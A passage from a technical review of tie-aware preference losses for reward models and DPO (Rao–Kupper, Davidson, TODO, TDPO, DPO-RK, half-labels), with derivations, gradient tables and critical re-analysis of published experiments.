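A second set of experiments on Mistral-7B compared more methods and gave mixed results. On data without ties, TODO had higher accuracy than DPO on UltraFeedback (77.2% against 76.4%) but a lower MT Bench score (5.85 against 5.94). On human votes from Chatbot Arena, it had lower accuracy (76.8% against 77.5%) and almost the same MT Bench score (5.52 against 5.50). SimPO, a DPO variant that doesn't model ties, had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback without ties (77.8%). These TODO scores match those that Guo and colleagues list elsewhere for $\alpha = 0.1$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, TODO was slightly more accurate than DPO on both datasets,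 but its MT Bench score was lower than DPO's on UltraFeedback (5.73) and higher on Chatbot Arena (5.69).

The differences in accuracy are all about one percentage point or less. The UltraFeedback test set has 1,500 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A constant margin may help a little, but these results don't show that it does.

On UltraFeedback without ties, training diverged at the larger margins ($\alpha = 0.8$ and 1.2), but it remained stable at both when a fifth of the pairs were ties. This may be because tied pairs pull rewards together, while consistent wins only push them apart. The Chatbot Arena data fit this explanation less well, since training at $\alpha = 1.2$ diverged there with or without ties.

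## How a training loss uses labelled ties

When annotators record ties, a developer doesn't have to guess how often they saw no difference. The loss can treat a tie as an outcome with its own probability, or it can keep BT and give each tied pair a label of one half. The two approaches give the same loss at one popular parameter setting.

### A term for wins and a term for ties

Maximum likelihood needs one term for clear pairs and another for tied pairs:

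$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{clear}}\log P(y_w \succ y_l) \;-\; \sum_{\text{tied}}\log P(y_1 \sim y_2)$$

Under Rao–Kupper, the tie probability equals $\theta^2-1$ times the product of the two win probabilities. A clear pair therefore contributes $-\log\sigma(\hat\Delta-\alpha)$, and a tied pair contributes

$$-\log\sigma(\hat\Delta-\alpha)-\log\sigma(-\hat\Delta-\alpha)-\log(\theta^2-1)$$

The loss on a tie equals the loss on a win for $y_1$ plus the loss on a win for $y_2$, apart from the constant at the end. A developer who fixes $\theta$ can therefore use ordinary margin-loss code and enter each tied pair twice, once with each response as the winner. In the earlier example of 50 wins, 20 losses and 30 ties, this gives 80 wins and 50 losses. With $\alpha = 0.69$ the loss is lowest at $\hat\Delta = 0.69$, which is the Rao–Kupper estimate (own derivation). The constant matters only if training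 also adjusts $\theta$. The win terms are lowest at $\theta = 1$, but the constant makes the loss on a tie infinite there.

Liu and colleagues used this loss to train the separate reward network in their simulation. Replacing $\hat\Delta$ with the policy's log-ratio formula adapts the loss to DPO. Liu and colleagues call the result TDPO, Guo and colleagues call it TODO, and Chen and colleagues call it DPO-RK. The three losses differ only in the parameter $\theta$, which is 5 in TDPO, 3 in DPO-RK and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ in TODO's main experiments. Any difference in their results must therefore come from $\theta$, the data or the training setup.

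The parameter also determines whether the trained model ever predicts a tie. A tie is the most probable verdict for two equal responses only if $\theta$ is above 2, so with $\theta = 1.65$, TODO never predicts one. Guo and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the most probable of the three verdicts is a win for the preferred response. At this setting, their measure is the same as ordinary preference accuracy (own derivation).

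Chen and colleagues' other loss, DPO-D, uses Davidson's probabilities. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as "gated", meaning that one part determines whether the verdict is decisive, and then BT determines the winner. The loss on a clear pair is therefore the ordinary BT loss plus $-\log P(\text{no tie})$, whereas the Rao–Kupper loss doesn't split this way.

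Chen and colleagues set $\nu = 1$. As in the earlier Elo example, Davidson's win probability is then $\sigma(\hat\Delta/2)^2$ and its tie probability is $2\,\sigma(\hat\Delta/2)\,\sigma(-\hat\Delta/2)$. Apart from an additive constant, the negative logarithms of these probabilities are twice the BT loss at $\hat\Delta/2$ with ties labelled one half. Since $\hat\Delta$ is proportional to $\beta$ in DPO, DPO-D at $\nu = 1$ is ordinary DPO with ties labelled one half and $\beta$ halved (own derivation).

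### How hard a tie pulls

The gradient shows what each label does to the learned strength. Below, the *push* is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to $\hat\Delta$, so a positive push makes training raise $\hat\Delta$. In DPO, the update to the policy also includes a factor of $\beta$. (Chen and colleagues leave this factor out of their printed gradients for wins and ties, and Guo and colleagues leave it out only for ties.)

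If a developer labels a tied pair as a win for $y_1$, BT gives a push of $\sigma(-\hat\Delta)$, which is positive at every $\hat\Delta$ and equals $0.5$ when the rewards are equal. So training keeps pushing the rewards of the tied responses apart. Guo and colleagues show a real example from a binarized version of UltraFeedback, in which two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5, yet the dataset marks one as preferred.

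The other treatments all pull towards zero:

$$\text{split tie: } -\tfrac12\tanh\frac{\hat\Delta}{2} \qquad \text{Rao–Kupper: } -\frac{\sinh\hat\Delta}{\kappa+\cosh\hat\Delta} \qquad \text{Davidson: } -\frac{\sinh(\hat\Delta/2)}{2\left[\nu+\cosh(\hat\Delta/2)\right]}$$

The table gives the push in each case (own calculation). As before, $\kappa = (1+\theta^2)/2\theta$. Chen and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both derive $\sigma(\alpha-\hat\Delta)-\sigma(\alpha+\hat\Delta)$, and the Rao–Kupper formula is a shorter form of this expression.

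| Loss | Win, $\hat\Delta=1$ | Tie, $\hat\Delta=0$ | Tie, $\hat\Delta=1$ | Tie, $\hat\Delta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT, tie labelled as a win for $y_1$ | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| BT, split tie | 0.27 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.45 |
| TODO, $\theta=1.65$ | 0.38 | 0 | −0.44 | −0.89 |
| DPO-RK, $\theta=3$ | 0.52 | 0 | −0.37 | −0.85 |
| TDPO, $\theta=5$ | 0.65 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.79 |
| DPO-D, $\nu=1$ | 0.38 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.32 |

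A larger $\theta$ weakens the pull of each tie in drawing the two rewards together and strengthens the push of each win in driving them apart. A judge with a high threshold often calls ties, so one more tie gives little information, but a win from that judge is strong evidence of a difference.

DPO-RK and DPO-D both assume that equal responses tie half the time, but at $\hat\Delta = 1$ a labelled tie pushes $\hat\Delta$ toward zero three times as strongly in DPO-RK. The strength of the push is the slope of the tie's log-probability, which is steeper under Rao–Kupper because Davidson's model gives a higher probability to ties between unequal responses. Between $\hat\Delta = 0$ and $\hat\Delta = 1$, the tie probability falls from 0.50 to 0.42 under Rao–Kupper but only to 0.47 under Davidson.

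The policy and the reference policy are the same at the start of DPO training, so every $\hat\Delta$ is zero. A modelled or split tie therefore has no effect until other pairs have moved the policy. The tie then pulls the policy's odds between the two responses back towards the reference odds, so the policy can still strongly favour one of them if the reference policy did.

### The wrong θ can be worse than no tie model

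With the right $\theta$, the expected gradient is zero at the true strength, so the loss removes the attenuation. But all three groups set $\theta$ by hand. Suppose the judges follow Rao–Kupper with $\theta = 5$ and the true strength is 1, so that they prefer the better response 35% of the time, declare a tie 58% of the time and prefer the worse response 7% of the time. The table shows the strength to which each loss converges (own calculation).

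| Loss | Learned strength |
|---|---|
| BT, split ties | 0.58 |
| Rao–Kupper, $\theta=1.65$ | 0.48 |
| Rao–Kupper, $\theta=3$ | 0.70 |
| Rao–Kupper, $\theta=5$ | 1.00 |
| Rao–Kupper, $\theta=10$ | 1.54 |

At $\theta = 1.65$, the tie model does worse than BT with split ties. It assigns ties a low probability, so 58 of them count as strong evidence that the responses are close. Since the dataset records the ties, a developer could avoid this by training $\theta$ along with the network.

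### Keeping BT with a label of one half

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* extends the split tie to labels with any number of grades. Each label $Z$ is a number from 0 to 1, and the loss is

$$-Z\log\sigma(\hat\Delta)-(1-Z)\log\sigma(-\hat\Delta)$$

A win for $y_1$ has $Z = 1$, a tie has $Z = 0.5$, and "slightly better" might have $Z = 0.75$. The paper suggests giving the grades a numerical meaning by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the first response.

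The push is $Z-\sigma(\hat\Delta)$, so on average training stops where $\sigma(\hat\Delta)$ equals the mean label. BT then recovers the true strength exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x,y_1,y_2] = \sigma(\Delta)$$

This equality follows from BT and the "wisdom of the crowd" assumption.

The paper proves that annotators who satisfy the assumption can exist for any true preference probability, provided the scale runs from 0 to 1. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first response, 60% of the labels could be "better" and 40% "same", for a mean of 0.8. The proof shows that the assumption is consistent, but it doesn't show whether annotators behave this way, and in the example they would never pick the worse response.

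Davidson judges with $\nu = 1$ satisfy the assumption if we halve every strength, and we can choose $\beta$ to compensate for the halving. Rao–Kupper judges violate it, so using the half-label leads to the attenuation derived earlier. If the mean label is wrong, adding grades or annotators doesn't help.

The earlier repair for Rao–Kupper judges counts a tie as $1/(\theta+1)$ of a win for each response. This is the same as keeping the label of one half and multiplying the loss of each tied pair by $2/(\theta+1)$, which is one third at $\theta = 5$ (own derivation).

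### Less noise from the same target

The main theoretical result in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* is that finer labels never increase Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random signs. One labelling system is finer than another if each of its labels is the average of the coarser labels that could have been given in its place. For example, a label of 0.5 is the average of a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. Rademacher complexity appears in bounds on the gap between training and test performance, so the bound with finer labels is at least as good as with win-or-lose labels. The paper extends the result to DPO.

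When judges violate the crowd assumption, labelling a tie as one half is still less noisy than labelling it by coin flip, but both methods lead to the same attenuated strengths.

To test the theory, the researchers used a strong 27-billion-parameter reward model as a teacher. They converted its preference probabilities into labels with two, three or five grades, or used the probabilities themselves, and trained two small models on each kind of label. On RewardBench, a benchmark from outside the training data, Llama-3.2-1B scored 76.7% with two grades, 80.2% with three, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. Gemma-2-2B rose from 82.4% with two grades to 85.8% with three, and using five made no further difference. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset barely changed. The researchers generated the labels to satisfy their assumption, so the experiment shows that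 less noise helps but doesn't test whether human ties satisfy the assumption.

A second experiment kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. In the table, the loss compares the model's predicted probabilities with the teacher's.

| Share of ties | Llama: held-out / RewardBench | Llama: loss | Gemma: held-out / RewardBench | Gemma: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% / 76.6% | 1.04 | 93.6% / 83.2% | 6.48 |
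| 25% | 93.4% / 76.7% | 0.33 | 94.7% / 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 93.4% / 75.5% | 0.42 | 95.3% / 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 92.7% / 77.5% | 0.53 | 95.2% / 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 34.3% / 44.2% | 0.69 | 48.1% / 49.3% | 0.69 |

The paper concludes that a certain share of ties improves learning. The evidence that ties improve accuracy is thin, since the held-out gains are one or two points, standard deviations across runs reach 1.8 points, and RewardBench shows no trend. The effect on the loss is much larger. A model that gives every pair even odds has a loss of 0.69. Without ties, Gemma ranked 94% of held-out pairs correctly but still had a loss of 6.48, which means that its predicted probabilities were on average far more extreme than the teacher's. Replacing a quarter of the clear pairs with ties fixed most of this. Here, ties mainly reduced the learned strengths, which had grown too large, and had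 little effect on the ranking.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* also objects to tie models, arguing that a reward model does not need to predict ties, so the extra parameter is an unnecessary burden, and that five grades would need even more parameters. Reinforcement learning never uses the tie probability, but that probability determines how much a tie should count when the model learns the strengths. The half-label has no parameter to tune because it fixes the weight of a tie at one, which is also an assumption about the judges.

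### Learning the thresholds

Newer work addresses the objection about extra parameters by learning them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses several thresholds to divide the scale of reward differences into intervals, one for each grade. The middle interval is the tie. With three grades and symmetric thresholds, this is the Rao–Kupper loss with a learned $\theta$.

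If the thresholds are learned and every training pair already falls in its correct interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number greater than one always lowers the loss, so both grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty on large thresholds. The learned $\theta$ may then reflect the strength of the penalty as well as the judges' behavior.

They trained three base models on two human-labelled datasets with seven grades, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on two benchmarks. The symmetric version beat soft labels in 11 of the 12 comparisons. It beat all three alternatives (soft labels, margins and a loss weighted by the strength of preference) in only 7, so the paper's claim that its methods "consistently match or exceed the baselines" is too strong. The soft labels were also chosen by hand, so their poor results aren't evidence against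 labels that match the vote.

Fitting thresholds after training worked less well than training them jointly with the reward model. On HelpSteer2's test set, the jointly trained model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time, compared with at most 16.1% for the other reward models, whose thresholds were added later.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) grades single responses instead of pairs. Its reward model gives each response a probability distribution over whole-number ratings, and the probability that a response wins is the probability that it draws a higher rating than the other. Two responses can draw the same rating, so the model implies a tie probability, but its loss uses only the probability that the chosen response wins. For pairs labelled as ties, the loss could include the negative logarithm of the probability of equal ratings (own observation).

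## Experiments on datasets with labelled ties

Three groups have trained language models with a tie-aware loss on data that include labelled ties, and all three report an improvement over DPO. How to interpret this improvement depends on how the DPO baseline handled the ties. If the baseline counted every tie as a win for one of the responses, the tie-aware loss may do better only because it avoids bad labels. A baseline that drops the ties is harder to beat, because the tie-aware loss then has to gain something useful from the tied pairs. A baseline that labels each tie as one half is harder still to beat, since it uses the same information without a tie model.

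| Experiment | What counted as a tie | Model trained | Tie parameter | What the DPO baseline did with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | Llama3-70b or Qwen2-72b called the responses equally good | Pythia-2.8B | $\theta = 5$ | Took them as wins |
| TODO, main experiments | Equal GPT-4 scores | Mistral-7B, Llama 3-8B | $\theta = 1.65$ | Took them as wins, or trained on other pairs instead |
| TODO, further comparisons | Equal GPT-4 scores, or votes by Chatbot Arena users | Mistral-7B | $\theta = 1.11$ to $3.32$ | Took them as wins, or trained on other pairs instead |
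| DPO-RK and DPO-D, translation | Closest automatic quality scores | BLOOMZ-mt-7b | $\theta = 3$, $\nu = 1$ | Dropped them in one version, took them as wins in another |
| DPO-RK and DPO-D, summarization | Smallest preference strength under an earlier DPO model | Pythia-2.8B | $\theta = 3$, $\nu = 1$ | Dropped them in one version, took them as wins in another |

### Where the ties came from

The Chatbot Arena ties are the only ones in this table that people declared. For TDPO, Liu and colleagues showed a language model a query and two responses and asked it to answer only "Yes" or "No" to whether the responses were equally good.

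Guo and colleagues identified ties from GPT-4's overall scores in UltraFeedback, which combine ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. The two responses have equal scores in 17.0% of the dataset's 383,000 pairs and in 12.1% of the binarized version's pairs. They also found that 29.4% of the votes in a public collection of Chatbot Arena conversations were ties.

To build their tied pairs for translation, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two non-identical translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of the training pairs were ties.

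The TL;DR summarization dataset has a winner for each pair but no scores. Chen and colleagues trained DPO on all of it, then relabelled the pair with the smallest learned strength for each prompt as a tie. This produced about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the pairs. To check these ties, they swapped the winner and loser in each one and trained DPO again. The new model beat human-written summaries in 60.9% of comparisons, against 58.6% for the model trained with the original winners. With 256 test summaries, the standard error of each figure is about 3 points, so the swap made no detectable difference, which is consistent with the pairs being close.

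These constructed ties are closer than most ties in real data would be. Thirty-two translations form up to 496 pairs, and Chen and colleagues took only the closest and the most lopsided. This leaves out the pairs in between, where the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models differ most in their predictions of how often judges declare a tie.

### Does the tie parameter fit the ties?

The tie counts from HH-RLHF allow a check on $\theta = 5$, the value Liu and colleagues used. As calculated earlier, this value would put the true strengths of 83.6% of the pairs between −1.03 and 3.85. Ties are least likely at the upper end of this range, where the Rao–Kupper model still gives them a probability of 9.2%. Even if all the pairs in the range were at that end and no pairs outside it tied, 7.7% of the dataset would be ties. If the strengths were instead spread evenly over the range, the share would be about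 37% (own calculation).

Llama3-70b labelled only 0.5% of the pairs as ties and Qwen2-72b labelled 2.2%, so $\theta = 5$ doesn't describe either judge.

It could still describe people. The question was strict. A judge who finds one response very slightly better should answer "No" when asked whether the two are "equally good", but might well choose a tie when asked which is better. When Liu and colleagues used the same language models to evaluate finished policies, they asked which response was more helpful and accepted "Neither" and "Both" as answers. That wording might have produced many more ties in the training data too.

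The other two groups chose tie parameters that are too small for their training data. A Rao–Kupper judge ties most often when the rewards are equal, so a dataset with a share $s$ of ties needs

$$\frac{\theta-1}{\theta+1} \ge s, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \theta \ge \frac{1+s}{1-s}$$

To match a tie rate of 30%, $\theta$ must be at least 1.86, but TODO's main experiments used 1.65. To match the 50% rate in the translation data, $\theta$ must be at least 3, and 3 is enough only if the two responses in every pair have equal rewards. Chen and colleagues used 3, although half of their pairs consisted of the best and worst of 32 translations (own calculation).

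Choosing the share of ties by hand causes a further problem. Suppose a developer samples ties $w$ times as often as wins. Under Davidson's model, this multiplies the odds of a tie by $w$ in every pair, which is the same as replacing $\nu$ with $w\nu$. The preference strengths stay correct as long as the developer adjusts $\nu$. The Rao–Kupper model has no such adjustment. The ratio of wins to losses still matches the judge's original threshold $\theta$, but the tie rate now matches a larger one, so no single $\theta$ fits both (own derivation). Liu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both varied the share of ties while using the Rao–Kupper loss.

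### Baselines that took ties as wins

Because ties were rare in their labelled data, Liu and colleagues combined the tied pairs with randomly chosen pairs that had a clear preference, making datasets with different proportions of ties. They trained Pythia-2.8B on each dataset with TDPO and with DPO. One language model labelled the ties, and another judged which policy's responses were more helpful.

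TDPO's win rate against DPO rose with the share of ties in the data. With Llama3-70b as labeler and Qwen2-72b as judge, TDPO won more than half of the comparisons whenever that share exceeded 20%. It did slightly worse with the roles reversed, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Qwen2-72b's looser standard for ties. Since the labeler and the judge changed together, the change of judge could equally explain the difference.

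TDPO had its clearest advantage on datasets made up entirely of ties, where it won "significantly" more than half of the comparisons. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that modelling ties improves the reward model. But a pair modelled as a tie has no effect until other pairs have moved the policy, and these datasets contained no other pairs. The TDPO model in this comparison is therefore the starting model, apart from rounding errors (own derivation).

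Liu and colleagues don't describe the labels used to train the DPO baseline, but DPO can train on a dataset of ties only by treating each tie as a win, presumably for the response that HH-RLHF marks as chosen. So training with DPO on near-equal pairs labelled as wins made the starting model worse. That is a good reason not to label ties as wins, but dropping the ties would have avoided the problem just as well.

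When fewer of the pairs are ties, TDPO does learn from the clear pairs, and its loss differs from DPO's on those pairs too. Liu and colleagues didn't include a baseline trained only on the clear pairs, which would have separated the effect of the ties from that of the margin.

Guo and colleagues also trained on data without ties. Each training set had 20,000 pairs, so a higher share of ties meant fewer pairs with a clear preference. The table shows DPO's score followed by TODO's. The RewardBench score is the average accuracy over its five categories, in per cent.

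| Share of ties | Mistral-7B: MT Bench | Mistral-7B: RewardBench | Llama 3-8B: MT Bench | Llama 3-8B: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 / 6.74 | 71.03 / 73.64 | 6.69 / 6.74 | 74.96 / 76.01 |
| 10% | 6.35 / 6.62 | 71.87 / 73.66 | 6.52 / 6.67 | 74.45 / 76.81 |
| 20% | 6.20 / 6.41 | 71.66 / 72.58 | 6.73 / 6.91 | 74.95 / 75.97 |
| 30% | 6.14 / 6.24 | 69.23 / 72.53 | 6.71 / 6.69 | 74.59 / 75.45 |

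TODO scored higher than DPO in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception is Llama 3-8B on MT Bench at 30% ties, where TODO scored marginally lower, although the paper says it won on MT Bench with every training set. TODO was also ahead when the training data had no ties, in which case it is just DPO with a constant margin. If TODO led because of how it treats ties, its lead should grow as DPO trains on more ties as wins. On MT Bench, its lead with Mistral-7B instead shrinks from 0.28 to 0.10. The other three columns show no steady trend.

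TODO's lead on RewardBench comes almost entirely from one category, which contains pairs from older preference datasets. With ties in the training data, TODO leads in this category by 11 to 12 points for Mistral-7B and by 6 to 7 points for Llama 3-8B. Without ties, it still leads by 12 points for Mistral-7B and 5 points for Llama 3-8B. Averaged over the other four categories, its lead in the six comparisons with ties ranges from −1.8 to +1.5 points, with a mean of −0.1 (own calculation).

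Llama 3-8B's average score on the six tests of knowledge and reasoning lies between 70.4 and 71.1 for every method and share of ties. Mistral-7B's average varies more, but ties do not explain the variation. With 30% ties, Mistral-7B averaged 65.6 after DPO and 67.4 after TODO, both below the 69.3 it scored before preference training.

Guo and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal share of ties, because several of TODO's best results came from mixed datasets. But the best share differs between models and benchmarks. For Mistral-7B it is 0% on MT Bench, 10% on RewardBench and 20% on the six tests, where the score is 71.2 with ties and 71.0 without. Choosing the best of four similar results would often produce a pattern like this by chance.

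### Baselines that dropped the ties

Chen and colleagues used the same data to compare DPO without the ties, DPO with the ties treated as wins, DPO-RK and DPO-D. They ran each method at several values of $\beta$ and plotted the quality of the trained policy against its KL divergence from the reference. A method is better on this plot if it reaches the same quality with less divergence, or higher quality with the same divergence.

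Summarization gives the most useful comparison because the four methods cover similar ranges of divergence. Quality is the share of 256 comparisons in which PairRM, a separate reward model, ranked the policy's summary above the human-written one. The reference policy's share was 37.5%. The table groups runs with roughly similar divergence, shown in brackets.

| Divergence | Ties dropped | Ties as wins | DPO-RK | DPO-D |
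|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 | 57.8% (3.8) | 58.6% (4.5) | 61.7% (4.3) | – |
| 6 to 8 | 59.0% (5.8) | 57.8% (7.6) | 65.6% (6.2) | 64.8% (6.8) |
| 10 to 13 | 63.7% (10.0) | – | 68.0% (12.5) | 67.2% (9.9) |
| 17 to 27 | 62.5% (26.8) | 57.4% (17.2) | 67.6% (22.2) | 68.8% (22.5) |
| 54 to 71 | 71.5% (57.1) | 69.5% (70.7) | 67.2% (62.6) | 71.5% (54.1) |

Except in the last row, both tie-aware losses beat DPO without ties by about 4 to 7 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, and all the runs used one random seed and the same test set, so no single row is convincing. But the advantage appears at several values of $\beta$, which is the best evidence in the three studies that tied pairs can be useful. However, the highest win rate of any method was 71.5%, which both DPO-D and DPO without ties reached.

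Chen and colleagues report a similar advantage on Chinese–English translation. DPO-RK reached a BLEURT score of 67.1 at a divergence of 11.7 and DPO-D at 13.3, whereas DPO without ties reached it at 29.0. When ties were counted as wins, DPO never exceeded 66.6.

The comparison with dropped ties is incomplete, however. DPO's divergence fell as $\beta$ rose, and it scored 67.1 at $\beta = 1.2$, 1.5 and 1.55, but no run used a larger $\beta$ or showed how DPO without ties performs at a divergence of 12. At divergences between 27 and 30, where the methods overlap, DPO scored 67.1 and the tie-aware losses scored 66.9 (own observation). A larger $\beta$ might have given ordinary DPO the same quality and low divergence without any ties.

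The French–English results show no clear benefit from modelling ties. At a divergence of 10 to 11, DPO without ties and DPO-RK both scored 76.5, and DPO-D scored 76.6. Even DPO with ties treated as wins reached 76.4 at a divergence of 8.5.

In French, ordinary DPO scored higher on COMET, another automatic measure of translation quality. Its best score was 86.5 with or without the ties, compared with 86.1 for DPO-RK and 86.3 for DPO-D. Many of the DPO-RK translations were also too long. Chen and colleagues describe how a policy can exploit BLEURT by producing long, repetitive translations, which they identify by a length of more than 1.5 times the reference and a COMET score below the starting model's. They associate this mainly with high divergence. DPO-RK at $\beta = 1.2$ meets both criteria at a divergence of only 11.8, so its BLEURT score of 76.3 isn't evidence of good translation (own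 observation).

In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also report improvements over DPO in mathematical reasoning. Mathematics is a natural setting for ties because two solutions can take different steps and both be correct.

The TODO experiments allow a rougher comparison with dropping ties. TODO was trained on a mixture of ties and clear pairs, and DPO on 20,000 clear pairs. On MT Bench, Mistral-7B scored 6.62, 6.41 and 6.24 with TODO at the three shares of ties, and 6.46 with DPO. Llama 3-8B scored 6.67, 6.91 and 6.69 with TODO, and 6.69 with DPO. This is a demanding test for TODO, because replacing ties with new clear pairs takes more annotation than dropping them. In these experiments, for a fixed number of pairs, ties weren't reliably more useful than clear pairs.

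Chatbot Arena is the only dataset here in which human voters declared the ties. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 20,000 of its pairs in 96 languages. Either none of the pairs were ties or 17% were, which they describe as the natural share in their dataset. They found 29.4% ties in the public collection and don't explain the difference, though leaving out "both are bad" votes could account for it. The accuracies below are for 1,500 test pairs.

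| Method | Accuracy, no ties | Accuracy, 17% ties | MT Bench, no ties | MT Bench, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% | 5.50 | 5.71 |
| SimPO | 76.3% | 76.3% | 5.21 | 5.28 |
| TODO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 76.8% | 78.5% | 5.52 | 5.83 |
| TODO, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 77.0% | 77.9% | 5.53 | 5.58 |
| TODO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 77.5% | 77.9% | 5.69 | 5.78 |
| TODO, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 77.3% | 76.4% | 5.48 | 5.51 |

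With $\alpha = 0.1$, TODO is 2.1 points more accurate than DPO with ties counted as wins and 1.0 point more accurate than DPO without ties. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and $\alpha = 0.1$ is the best of the values Guo and colleagues tried. Still, at each of the three smaller values of $\alpha$, the results on both measures were better with ties than without them, which is mildly encouraging.

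The drop at $\alpha = 0.8$ may come partly from the paper's accuracy measure, which uses the most probable of the three verdicts. At this setting, the model predicts a tie whenever the learned strength is below 0.28, so ranking a close pair correctly does not raise its accuracy (own derivation).

On UltraFeedback, where the ties came from GPT-4's scores, adding ties didn't improve accuracy. TODO with $\alpha = 0.1$ fell from 77.2% without ties to 76.4% with 20% ties, which matched DPO's accuracy without ties. On MT Bench, TODO with ties scored 5.96 and DPO without ties scored 5.94. Training DPO on the ties as if they were wins lowered its accuracy to 75.0% and its MT Bench score to 5.55.

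### Would a label of one half do as well?

None of the three groups names ordinary DPO with ties labelled one half as a baseline, but Chen and colleagues ran an equivalent method, DPO-D with $\nu = 1$. It is the same as DPO with those labels and $\beta$ halved, apart from a factor of two in the loss. That factor should matter little because their optimizer, RMSprop, rescales the gradients. Their experiments with DPO-D and DPO-RK therefore compare labelling ties one half with using the Rao–Kupper loss.

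DPO-D and DPO-RK perform almost identically. In summarization, at a divergence of about 12.5, DPO-D won 67.6% and DPO-RK 68.0%. In Chinese–English translation, both reached 67.1. In French–English translation, DPO-D did as well as DPO-RK on BLEURT and slightly better on COMET. Chen and colleagues' results support using the ties, but don't show that a threshold model uses them better than a half-label does.

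This equivalence also helps explain why DPO did badly when ties were treated as wins. The winner of each tied pair had a slightly higher BLEURT score, and if the difference was too small to predict, the label was effectively random. A half-label has the same average loss as a random label, so running DPO-D at twice the $\beta$ of ordinary DPO should give both methods the same target on average, with less noise for DPO-D. The next table shows this comparison for Chinese–English translation, using this report's own pairing of the published runs.

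| $\beta$: DPO-D / DPO | BLEURT: DPO-D / DPO with ties as wins | Divergence: DPO-D / DPO with ties as wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.1 | 66.6 / 66.0 | 42.74 / 51.29 |
| 0.4 / 0.2 | 67.1 / 66.6 | 17.01 / 36.37 |
| 0.6 / 0.3 | 66.9 / 66.6 | 26.85 / 26.15 |
| 0.8 / 0.4 | 67.1 / 66.6 | 13.33 / 18.21 |
| 1.0 / 0.5 | 67.0 / 66.4 | 10.05 / 15.47 |

DPO-D has the higher score in every row and the lower divergence in all but one. The two methods differ mainly in how noisy their tie labels are, so this is the likely reason for the gap. A large network can memorise an arbitrary winner that it sees only a few times, instead of averaging out the noise.

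The best Chatbot Arena result, from TODO with $\alpha = 0.1$, also comes from a loss that is close to labelling ties one half. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, TODO's loss on a win approaches the BT loss, and its loss on a tie approaches twice the split-tie loss plus a constant. At $\alpha = 0.1$, TODO is therefore nearly the same as DPO with ties labelled one half and counted twice (own derivation). A Rao–Kupper judge with that threshold would declare at most 5% of pairs tied, but 17% are tied in the data, so matching the voters' threshold can't explain why TODO does well at this setting.

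### Learned strengths on held-out ties

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could distinguish ties from clear preferences. They built 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs from another Chinese–English test set, in the same way as for training. They then computed each pair's strength and chose the most probable verdict under one of the tie models. These are the accuracies at $\beta = 0.1$.

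| Training | Verdict rule | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties dropped | Rao–Kupper | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO, ties as wins | Rao–Kupper | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| DPO-RK | Rao–Kupper | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| DPO, ties dropped | Davidson | 84.4% | 46.3% | 65.3% |
| DPO, ties as wins | Davidson | 59.1% | 82.8% | 71.0% |
| DPO-D | Davidson | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

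The tie-aware losses score higher, but the test is biased in their favor. Under each rule, a pair counts as a tie when the absolute value of the strength is below a fixed cutoff, which is 0.85 for Rao–Kupper with $\theta = 3$ and 1.39 for Davidson with $\nu = 1$ (own derivation). DPO without ties produces much larger strengths, so a cutoff suited to DPO-RK is too low for it. Switching to Davidson's higher cutoff alone raises the same DPO model's overall score by 5 points. Fitting the cutoff to each model on separate data would have been fairer.

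The strengths can also be compared directly, without the cutoff. On clear pairs, DPO without ties assigned a mean strength of 8.2, which under BT implies that the better translation would win 99.97% of votes. On tied pairs, the mean was close to zero but the standard deviation was 13.2, so the model typically gave one translation a near-certain win, with no consistent pattern in which one it favoured.

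The mean on clear pairs was 2.9 for DPO-RK and 4.6 for DPO-D, and the standard deviation on tied pairs was 1.3 for DPO-RK and 2.0 for DPO-D. The ratio of that mean to that standard deviation is 2.2 for DPO-RK and 2.3 for DPO-D, but only 0.6 for DPO without ties and 0.5 for DPO with ties as wins (own calculation). Multiplying all the strengths by a constant wouldn't change these ratios, so the tie-aware losses did more than shrink the scale. At $\beta = 1$ the order is the same but the differences are smaller, with ratios of 1.8 for DPO-RK, 2.0 for DPO-D, 1.3 for DPO without ties and 0.9 for DPO with ties as wins.

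DPO without ties distorts preference strengths in the opposite direction from attenuation. The attenuation result assumes unlimited data and a network that learns the vote share of each pair. In this experiment, each pair had one label and the clear pairs were as clear as possible, so nothing in the data kept the strengths from growing. Tied pairs limited this growth, much as they did for the small reward models trained with half-labels.

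### Video reward models

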